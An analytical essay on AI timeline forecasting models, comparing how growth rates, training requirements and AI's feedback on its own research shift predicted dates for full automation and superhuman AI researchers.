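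Feedback can only save time while it is operating. As before, g is growth without AI's help, in OOMs a year, and m is the factor by which AI multiplies it. One OOM takes 1/g years without AI and 1/(g × m) years with it. The saving is the difference, added up over the whole distance to the requirement:

years saved = ∫ (1 − 1/m) / g dx

where x is the distance covered, in OOMs. Wherever m is 1, the saving is zero, so only the stretch where m is above 1 counts. The term 1 − 1/m is always below 1. AI therefore cannot save more time than the stretch would have taken without it, however fast progress becomes.

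The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the requirement is 10 OOMs away and AI speeds up progress only over the last 4.

| Speed-up over the last 4 OOMs | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| 2.5-fold | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| 10-fold | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 12 | 6 |

At 0.5 OOMs a year, the first 6 OOMs take 12 years in every row. The last 4 would take 8 years without AI and 3.2 years with a 2.5-fold speed-up, which saves 4.8 years. Raising the speed-up from 2.5-fold to 10-fold saves only another 2.4 years, and making it unlimited saves less than one more. Once AI has made progress a few times faster, the arrival date depends more on when the speed-up starts than on how large it becomes.

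Doubling the growth rate halves the time saved, as in the report's first example of feedback. With a 2.5-fold speed-up, the time saved falls from 4.8 years to 2.4.

The same reasoning gives approximate limits for Davidson's best-guess scenario, in which the crossing takes five years, from 2039 to 2044. Without help from AI, it would take 14 years and end in 2053. If progress became instantaneous as soon as the crossing began, full automation would arrive in 2039. The disputes about diminishing returns and compute for experiments are therefore mainly about where the date falls between 2039 and 2053. A software intelligence explosion would make the last few years far more dramatic, but it would bring the date forward by at most five years.

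These limits are approximate because the Full Takeoff Model makes research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so some of the help comes before the crossing starts. Stronger feedback would therefore make the crossing start slightly earlier.

### Why a wider gap brings AI sooner

For a fixed requirement, a wider effective FLOP gap brings full automation forward, even though a wider gap takes longer to cross. The end of the gap stays where it is, so widening the gap moves its beginning closer to the present. AI that can do 20% of tasks then arrives earlier and has longer to speed up progress towards full automation.

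In the invented example, the requirement is still 10 OOMs away, growth without AI is 0.5 OOMs a year, and AI speeds up progress 2.5-fold throughout the gap.

| Gap | Years until the gap begins | Years to cross it | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 6 OOMs | 8 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

Each additional 2 OOMs in the gap makes the crossing 1.6 years longer but ends it 2.4 years earlier. This is why some of Davidson's "aggressive" inputs lead to later dates. A narrow gap is aggressive because it makes the final transition quick, but it also means that AI provides little help until shortly before that transition.

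The result depends on holding the requirement fixed. If the modeller instead fixes the point at which AI can do 20% of tasks, a wider gap raises the requirement and delays full automation. In the example, if the gap begins after 12 years, widening it from 4 OOMs to 6 delays full automation from 15.2 years to 16.8.

The right choice depends on what the modeller has learned. If the gap is wider because AI became useful earlier than expected, and the modeller has learned nothing new about the hardest tasks, full automation should come sooner. It should come later if the gap is wider because the hardest tasks turned out to be more difficult than expected. Davidson acknowledges this second possibility in the case for a slow takeoff, where he treats a wide gap as a reason to raise the training requirement.

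The evidence also limits how wide the gap can be. In Davidson's model, the distance from 1% automation to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 8 OOMs, AI would be able to do 20% of tasks at 10²⁸ FLOP and 1% at 10²⁴. When Davidson was writing, developers had already done a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but AI revenue was far below 1% of the world's wages, or roughly $500 billion a year, so a gap that wide was hard to reconcile with the evidence.

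Davidson's best guess was that the distance from 1% to 20% is about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, or larger. He halved the first distance in the model so that users could choose fairly wide gaps without implying that AI was already doing much more work than it was. For a given gap and requirement, the model may therefore have AI start helping too late and underestimate how much time feedback saves.

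Davidson concluded that full automation will probably happen by 2060 unless the requirement is high and the gap is narrow. The 10³⁹ row of the earlier table shows why both conditions are needed. Bio Anchors gives 2062 for that requirement, but with a gap of 6 OOMs the Full Takeoff Model gives 2050, or 2054 if the printed shift is correct. Davidson allows for some exceptions, since returns to research could be poor, growth in research spending has to slow eventually, and AI could be valuable to the economy without being much use for AI research. The last exception looks unlikely, given how much of Anthropic's R&D work AI already does.

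## Changing the inputs while keeping the structure

Switching off the effects of partial automation in the Full Takeoff Model moves its date for full automation from 2040 to 2053. Leaving this feedback on and correcting the inputs with data available by 2025 moves the date by almost as much, about 11 years.

### The Full Takeoff Model with newer inputs

In 2025 John Crox reran the online version of the model with two changes, first separately and then together:

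| What changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The new growth rates came from Epoch AI's measurements. Physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Crox put growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings. To match the threefold gain in efficiency, he kept Davidson's returns to software research at 1.25 and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3.

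Growth rose from 0.40 to 1.08 OOMs a year, or about 12-fold. If that rate had lasted, the 18 years from the model's start in 2022 to 2040 would have shrunk to about seven, even with no change in the feedback. In the model, the date moved only a little over five years earlier, probably because the size of the largest training run is capped. Crox modelled the faster growth in compute mainly by making the largest run's share of the world's AI chips rise more quickly. In the original settings, this share reaches its 10% ceiling in about 2029, and physical compute then grows by only about 25% a year. A faster rise reaches the ceiling sooner, so unless Crox also raised the ceiling, 12-fold growth lasts only a few years.

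The second change lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, or by 3.7 OOMs. This saved eight years by itself. Together, the two changes saved less time than the sum of their separate effects, because a lower requirement leaves fewer OOMs for faster growth to cover.

Crox's headline date of 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios he worked out in a spreadsheet. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the conservative one in about 2035, and the aggressive one by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The spreadsheet leaves out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, so it is a threshold-crossing model for most of the period.

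Crox also estimated what would happen in the central scenario without that final acceleration. In 2029, developers would train AI with about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP of effective compute, which he considered roughly enough for full automation. He concluded that feedback brings the date forward by only one to two years. But 5 × 10³¹ FLOP is a quarter of his requirement, and reaching it would take about nine more months at that scenario's growth rates. Even with that correction, feedback brings the date forward by far less than the 13 years found with the original inputs.

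### A requirement inferred from the AI of 2024

Crox acknowledges that his lower requirement is the more debatable of the two changes. Bio Anchors based the requirement on biology, whereas Crox extrapolated it from existing AI.

In Davidson's best guesses, 6 OOMs separate AI that can do 1% of tasks from AI that can do all of them. Crox estimated that leading systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, counted with 2022 algorithms, which left about 5.3 OOMs to go on his version of the automation curve.

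The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. He pointed to tests in which AI matched human researchers on tasks lasting up to a few hours, and to what AI tools might be worth to their users. A researcher who earns $500,000 a year and would pay $500 a month for such tools values them at about 1% of salary. Neither observation measures the share of research that AI can take over.

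The late-2028 date is much less sensitive than the 2032 date to the guessed starting share, because it assumes faster growth. If every doubling of the automated share takes the same number of OOMs, each takes about 0.9. Starting from 10% instead of 2.5% then lowers the requirement by 1.8 OOMs, and starting from 1% raises it by 1.2. Ignoring feedback, these changes move the date four and a half years earlier or three years later at the old growth rate, but less than two years either way at the new one.

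Crox also treated a share of research tasks as if it were a share of all tasks. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do 20% of AI research can do only about 6% of the economy's tasks. AI that could do 2.5% of research in 2024 could probably have done less than 1% of the economy's tasks, which implies a higher requirement for full automation. Crox defends this choice by arguing that once AI can do all AI research, progress becomes so fast that the rest of the economy is automated soon afterwards.

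The extrapolation also assumes that progress on easy tasks shows how hard the hardest ones are. That is true only if the 6-OOM distance is right, and Davidson's evidence for it was weak. Crox's conservative scenario starts from 1% and increases the distance to 8 OOMs, which gives a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Davidson's original figure.

Anthropic's later figures for its own R&D can be used to check Crox's estimates. Crox's central scenario has AI able to automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Anthropic's 26% for August 2026 fits well, but its 1% for March is below the 2.5% that Crox guessed for 2024. Anthropic counted work that AI actually did, whereas Crox estimated what AI could readily do. Still, the March figure suggests that Crox's guess for 2024 was too high, and the steep rise afterwards does not look like a curve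 that climbs by the same amount with each OOM.

Another estimate from outside the model is close to Crox's. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author gave a personal distribution for transformative AI centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The standard deviation was 3 orders of magnitude, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### The growth rate that Bio Anchors missed

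In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain why Bio Anchors had predicted such a late date. He mainly blamed its forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while the newer estimate was 200%. Alexander did not think the lack of feedback was the main problem, since Davidson's version included feedback and still gave 2043. Alexander also thought AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

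Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 0.23 OOMs per year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of 0.11 for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a benchmark. The later estimate was 0.48, so Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest comes from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

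With Epoch AI's growth data alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this overstates the effect of the growth data, because all three scenarios behind that date also lower the training requirement.

Alexander's growth multiples also differ from Crox's. He has effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year in the old forecasts and 10.7-fold in reality, while Crox has 2.5-fold and about 12-fold. The higher figures differ by only 0.05 OOMs a year. Both include threefold algorithmic progress, but Alexander has physical compute growing 3.6-fold and Crox about fourfold.

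The lower figures matter more. In Bio Anchors, spending doubles every two years from 2025 (1.41-fold growth a year), FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (1.32-fold a year), and algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year. Together, these multiply to 2.4-fold growth a year, which is close to Crox's figure and well below 3.6. Alexander may have taken the 3.6 from the growth of physical compute in Epoch AI's data. It could also describe the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster, but it is too high for the decades after that.

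The starting figure affects how much of the error was due to algorithms. Slow algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the shortfall in OOMs per year if the starting figure is 3.6-fold growth, but only a little over half if it is 2.4-fold, with physical compute explaining the rest. Algorithmic progress is the largest single error either way, but Alexander's claim that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close is better supported with the higher starting figure.

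The threefold estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, including gains from better data and from training after the initial run. This input contributed most to the error in Bio Anchors' forecast, and it is still one of the least certain.

### Changing the inputs without any feedback

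The same experiment is possible in a model that has no feedback to begin with. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 89 experts. Some of their questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar and the institute put the answers into the model. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's defaults:

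| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.2 |
| Growth of spending (% a year) | 34–91 | 6–20 | 6–11 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

The medians are up to 29 years apart, although the three versions share a structure and a distribution of requirements. Most of the difference comes from the growth of spending, followed by algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending has little effect.

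Hadshar used an earlier version of Epoch AI's model, so the default median here is 2036 rather than the later version's 2029. The later version assumes that spending grows by 146% to 246% a year. The earlier version used a slower range, but the research Epoch AI cited for it had found that spending roughly tripled each year, an increase of about 200%, so the faster range looks like a correction. If nothing else important changed between the versions, correcting that input made the median about seven years earlier.

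The tournament's dates are much less useful as forecasts. Only 14 to 19 experts answered each of these questions, and the forecasters would probably have rejected the model. Asked directly, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model produced 53% from their inputs. They also underestimated training costs. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 in 2022 was already about $50 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Across all the questions resolved so far, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple extrapolation of current trends, the method Epoch AI used to choose its defaults.

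Bio Anchors is at least as sensitive to its inputs. With the superforecasters' median answers, its date moves from 2050 to about 2090, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but expected spending to double only every 8.4 years.

Marius Hobbhahn moved the date earlier in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, and that AI would need less computation than the brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times more. He also gave the evolution and genome anchors much less weight. His best-guess inputs gave a median of about 2036, and his aggressive ones about 2032. Hobbhahn did not separate the effect of faster growth from that of a lower requirement. But his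 best guess is about 16 years earlier than Cotra's 2052 and includes no feedback, so changing the inputs can move the Bio Anchors date further than Davidson's new structure did.

### A threshold-crossing model with current growth

None of these tests shows what Bio Anchors would predict with its original requirement and the growth rates measured since. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to transformative AI as about 12 OOMs, which is the distance from 10²³ to 10³⁵ FLOP. With constant growth and no feedback, the crossing takes:

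| Growth of effective compute per year | OOMs per year | Years to cross | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 0.38 | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

The first row matches the actual Bio Anchors median, which is another reason to doubt that 3.6-fold was the model's growth rate. The match is partly luck, because growth in Bio Anchors is faster at first and slower later.

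Updating the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by 10 years if the old rate was 3.6-fold, or 20 years if it was 2.4-fold. Either way, a threshold-crossing model with the original requirement now gives a date in the early 2030s. With Crox's lower requirement, 5.3 OOMs at 12-fold growth take about five years from the end of 2024, which gives late 2029.

These simple calculations ignore any slowdown. Crox expects that spending can't keep growing at its current pace much beyond 2030, because each leading AI company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next generation of AI. At 10.7-fold growth, developers cover 10.3 of the 12 OOMs by 2030. If growth then fell to Bio Anchors' rate of 0.38 OOMs a year, the remaining 1.7 would take until about 2034.

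The calculation also treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth, which may be wrong. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were tiny compared with current training runs, so applying the result to the largest ones requires a long extrapolation. If the result holds, measured algorithmic progress would slow when spending slows. A modeller who assumes slower spending growth but keeps algorithms improving threefold a year would then predict too early a date.

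### How the order changes the answer

When a forecaster both raises the growth rate and adds feedback, the number of years due to feedback depends on which change comes first.

In the earlier illustration with a requirement 10 OOMs away, the original forecast is 20 years. Doubling the growth rate and adding a 2.5-fold speed-up over the last 4 OOMs brings this down to 7.6 years, a change of 12.4. The two orders divide it differently:

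| | Feedback added first | Feedback added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years due to feedback | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Years due to faster growth | 7.6 | 10 | 8.8 |

The order of the changes also matters in Crox's runs. The growth data shorten the timeline by a little over five years if added first, and by about three if added after the lower requirement.

Averaging over both orders attributes 3.6 years, or 29% of the change, to feedback. This treats the two changes equally, and their shares always add up to the total. Economists call this average the Shapley value, which comes from a method for dividing the gains from cooperation. Three changes have six possible orders, and the number rises quickly with more changes.

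The average still depends on what counts as one change. Suppose the modeller splits the faster growth into two equal steps, from 0.5 to 0.75 OOMs a year for better algorithms and from 0.75 to 1 for more compute. Feedback then saves 4.8 years if it is added first, 3.2 if it is added between the other two and 2.4 if it is added last. Its average saving falls from 3.6 years to about 3.5, although both forecasts are unchanged. The difference is small here but may not be in other models.

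The average, 3.6 years in the illustration, is also often the wrong figure to use. Adding feedback first, to the growth rates that forecasters believed in 2023, shows how much it changed the forecasts of that year, which is 4.8 years in the illustration. If the question is whether a model with current growth rates can do without feedback today, the relevant figure is the 2.4 years that result from adding it last.

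## Changing how research feedback is modelled

Two models can both include AI speeding up AI research and still give dates that are years apart. The clearest example is a pair of models from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published a timeline model alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In December 2025 it replaced that model with the AI Futures Model. With median parameters, the first model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the second in December 2031.

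The group defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the work an AI company's coding staff would do if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

### From task length to an automated coder

Bio Anchors based its training requirement on the brain, whereas the AI Futures Model bases its requirement on tests of recent AI systems. METR times skilled people on coding tasks, then estimates an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task can take those people before the AI's success rate drops below a chosen level, such as 80%.

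The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modeller guesses what time horizon such an AI would have, then extrapolates to find the effective compute needed to reach it. The horizon is hard to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether one month would be enough or whether the AI would need a horizon of 100 years.

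On the way to that requirement, the model repeats a loop:

- Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute.
- People and AI together supply coding labour. Extra work on one task makes up for very little missing work on another.
- Coding labour and computing power for experiments together produce research progress. How much each experiment yields also depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
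- Research progress makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns, and this raises effective compute for the next round.

The modeller supplies the company's computing power and its number of human researchers as fixed time series, so the model has no investment feedback.

### Where the five years went

The AI Futures Project divides the move from January 2027 to December 2031 roughly as follows:

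| Change to the model | Years later |
|---|---|
| Automation helps less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 |

The first row has two causes. The AI 2027 model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The forecasters had not noticed that they were assuming this.

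The older model also overestimated the speed-up from AI that was only partway to the superhuman coder milestone. It interpolated between the speed-up from present AI and the speed-up from a superhuman coder. An AI halfway there in orders of magnitude of effective compute was supposed to provide half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times faster, an AI halfway there would make it three times faster. A bug raised the intermediate values further. The group attributes about half of the difference in these values to the bug and half to its choice of method.

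The first two rows account for three of the five years and concern how research turns into progress. The other two years come from inputs, including 0.6 years because time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the group expected. This split is approximate because the group does not give the order in which it made the changes.

The comparison is between strong and weak feedback, so it doesn't show what the AI Futures Model would predict with no feedback. It does give a minimum for how much feedback shortened the older model's timeline. If weakening the help from early AI lengthened that timeline by two years, the original help must have shortened it by at least two years.

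### Two equations and eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a much simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's model has two equations, which one can write as

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1−f) times as much human work. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as S rises.

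The second equation models how progress feeds back into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly AI's share of tasks rises. Across Kwa's range for v, raising that share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's ranges imply an α of about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.25, automation has these effects:

| Share of research automated | Human work per remaining task | Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute |
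|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.07× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.19× | 1.12× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.78× | 1.49× |
| 99% | 100× | 3.16× | 2.36× |

The third column is (1/(1−f))^α, the immediate effect before ideas get harder to find. The last column is smaller because physical compute keeps growing at its own rate. That column is based on Kwa's figures for January 2026, when algorithms supplied 0.70 of the 1.11 orders of magnitude a year, taken as growth without AI's help.

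AI that does half of all research therefore adds only about 12% to the growth of effective compute. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, going from 25% to 50% automation would take 1.2 years without AI's help, and AI saves about a month. Going from 50% to 90% would take 2.4 years without help, and AI saves half a year. Going from 90% to 99% would take 2.7 years, and AI saves 1.2 years. Allowing for diminishing returns would reduce all three savings.

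Early automation moves the date so little because human labour is a minor input in this model. Kwa assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. Over three years, computing power grows almost 18-fold, which alone multiplies research output by more than six when ζ is 0.65. Automating 90% of tasks instead of 50% multiplies output by only 1.5.

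When half of the tasks are automated, the Full Takeoff Model gives an immediate uplift of up to 4.3, before any shortage of computing power for experiments, compared with 1.19 in Kwa's model. The Full Takeoff Model's figure is higher because plentiful AI work can make up for some of the missing human work, and because the total is raised to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.25.

Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, though the post gives both mid-2032 and late 2032. Uncertainty about how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much more effective compute it takes to automate more tasks affects this date most. The importance of labour relative to compute has only a modest effect, because automation and chip purchases make both plentiful.

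The parameter values are educated guesses, and Kwa deliberately chose some pessimistic assumptions, such as that AI never does 100% of the research and that AI work on one task can't replace human work on another. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Variations on a single model are too narrow a basis for that conclusion, but they do show that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't need strong early feedback.

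### When task length grows faster and faster

By default, the AI Futures Model also assumes that time horizons grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. This source of acceleration is easy to confuse with research feedback because both bend the curve upwards on a graph of time horizon by date.

Research feedback makes effective compute grow faster over time, whereas superexponential growth makes each unit of effective compute produce a larger increase in task length. Superexponential growth would have this effect even if nobody used AI for research.

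For example, suppose an AI can do one-hour tasks and an automated coder needs a horizon 15 doublings longer, or about 16 working years. If effective compute grows steadily and every doubling takes five months, the AI gets there in 75 months. If the first doubling takes five months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in about 40 months, so the forecast moves almost three years earlier without any feedback.

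In this model the time horizon sets the training requirement, so assuming superexponential growth lowers that requirement. Testing feedback with the other inputs fixed would mean switching off AI's help with research without changing the relationship between effective compute and task length.

Whether growth is superexponential or exponential can affect dates more than feedback does. In the AI 2027 model, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moves the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028, which narrows the gap between the two models from five years to a little over three. With Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, the same switch moves the automated coder in the AI Futures Model from 2029 to 2034. Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls this growth could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

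The argument for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect growth to become superexponential at some point, but we can't infer from it when that will happen. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question and prefers to estimate directly how much AI helps researchers.

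The data have not settled the question either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kokotajlo had already leaned towards a similar explanation for the faster growth of time horizons since 2024: companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. On this explanation, the faster growth would be a temporary boost, not a result of research feedback or superexponential growth.

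### What moved the forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons included faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement for the milestone. When a reader asked why the two forecasters still disagreed, the first reason the group listed was that Kokotajlo had time horizons doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5.

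By August, Lifland and colleagues had two more ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They still expect some superexponential growth in coding uplift, but their dates depend on it much less than they do when the forecast extrapolates time horizons.

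The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the uplift minus one to double. The uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the automated coder in May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, gives November 2027.

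This is a threshold-crossing model, although it extrapolates AI's help with research. Yet the AI Futures Project reports that it gives similar results to the full model, which includes feedback. So for a milestone this close, the model's structure seems to matter less than the measured growth rate.

All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, so the agreement is some evidence for those dates. But his general sense of how close AI is could easily have influenced all three sets of guesses.

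The November update was much larger, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group inferred the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than automated coding. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

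Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating it:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The three extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation but still give 2027 or 2028, so most of the change came from new evidence about the current pace. For the last row, the group reused its existing model and parameter distributions and discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate.

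The full model's date is five to seven months earlier than the date from the research taste extrapolation, the method most similar to it. Feedback accounts for only part of that gap, because the surviving simulations also tend to start with better research taste. Those simulations are also few and unusual. If METR's estimate was unlikely under the model because the model's equations are wrong, selecting the runs that match the estimate does not fix the equations. The group looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

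METR's estimate is even harder to fit into Kwa's simple model. At an α of 0.25, a 1.7-fold speed-up in effective compute would mean that AI had automated about 95% of research tasks. At the top of Kwa's range for α, it would still mean 88%, but Kwa guessed 25% to 50% for January. Either the estimate is too high or labour matters more than the model allows. AI might also improve the quality of research, which the equations leave out. The finding that early automation hardly moves the date holds only if α is that low. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code output that coding agents had more than doubled what its researchers produce, but at an α of 0.25 a doubling speeds up algorithmic progress by only 19%.

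Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the most extreme claims about limited computing power, but computing power could still limit progress later. The third stage also looks somewhat stronger, because some of the recent progress came from research getting easier. Davidson therefore greatly revised his expected date for automated research and moderately revised his view of whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

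Mowshowitz (2026) was less convinced by the new date. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### What a delay changes

Since August, the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm is of little use until someone trains an AI with it. The group can therefore estimate the effect of delaying a run. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

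The effect is probably so small because research continues during the delay. When the run starts, it can use six weeks of further improvements.

A waiting period before a company may use each new AI for its own research directly slows the feedback loop. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. In the model, if Anthropic kept this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

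These runs come closest to testing feedback in the AI Futures Model. A waiting period weakens the feedback loop without removing it, so the delays are a lower bound on the time that research feedback saves from 2027 onwards.

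## Checking whether feedback is already in the growth trends

Both kinds of model start from a growth rate for effective compute, which modellers usually measure from recent data. But AI companies can now raise more money because of what AI can already do, and their researchers already use AI to write code. The measured rate includes these effects, and nobody can observe how fast effective compute would have grown without them.

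If the growth trend already includes AI's contribution to AI progress, a threshold-crossing model that extends the trend carries that feedback into the future, so it isn't free of feedback. A feedback model that treats the same trend as growth without AI, and multiplies it by AI's full effect, counts today's contribution twice and predicts too early a date.

### Setting the multiplier to 1 at the start

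In a feedback model, growth is g × m, but the data show only the product, not AI's multiplier m. The remedy is to keep the measured rate and divide m by its value on the calibration date, when effective compute was E₀:

growth = measured growth × m(E) / m(E₀)

The ratio is 1 at the start and rises only when AI becomes more helpful than it already is.

Suppose effective compute is growing by 1.04 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and AI already makes that growth 1.3 times as fast as the 0.8 OOMs a year it would be without AI. Suppose also that the requirement is 6 OOMs away and that this multiplier, m, rises linearly from 1.3 now to 4 at the requirement.

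| Model | Starting growth (OOMs a year) | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Measured trend continues | 1.04 | 5.8 |
| Feedback, calibrated | 1.04 | 3.1 |
| Feedback, counted twice | 1.35 | 2.4 |

Counting the 1.3 twice makes the forecast about nine months too early. The table also shows how the measured trend can hide part of the effect of feedback. Feedback saves 4.4 years compared with a world in which AI gives no help, but only a little over two and a half years compared with the trend.

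The AI Futures Project's extrapolations from November 2026 also leave out any further speed-up from automation but carry forward whatever help AI gave while the group measured the trend. If that help was 1.7-fold, a milestone 12 months away at the current pace would be about 20 months away without AI.

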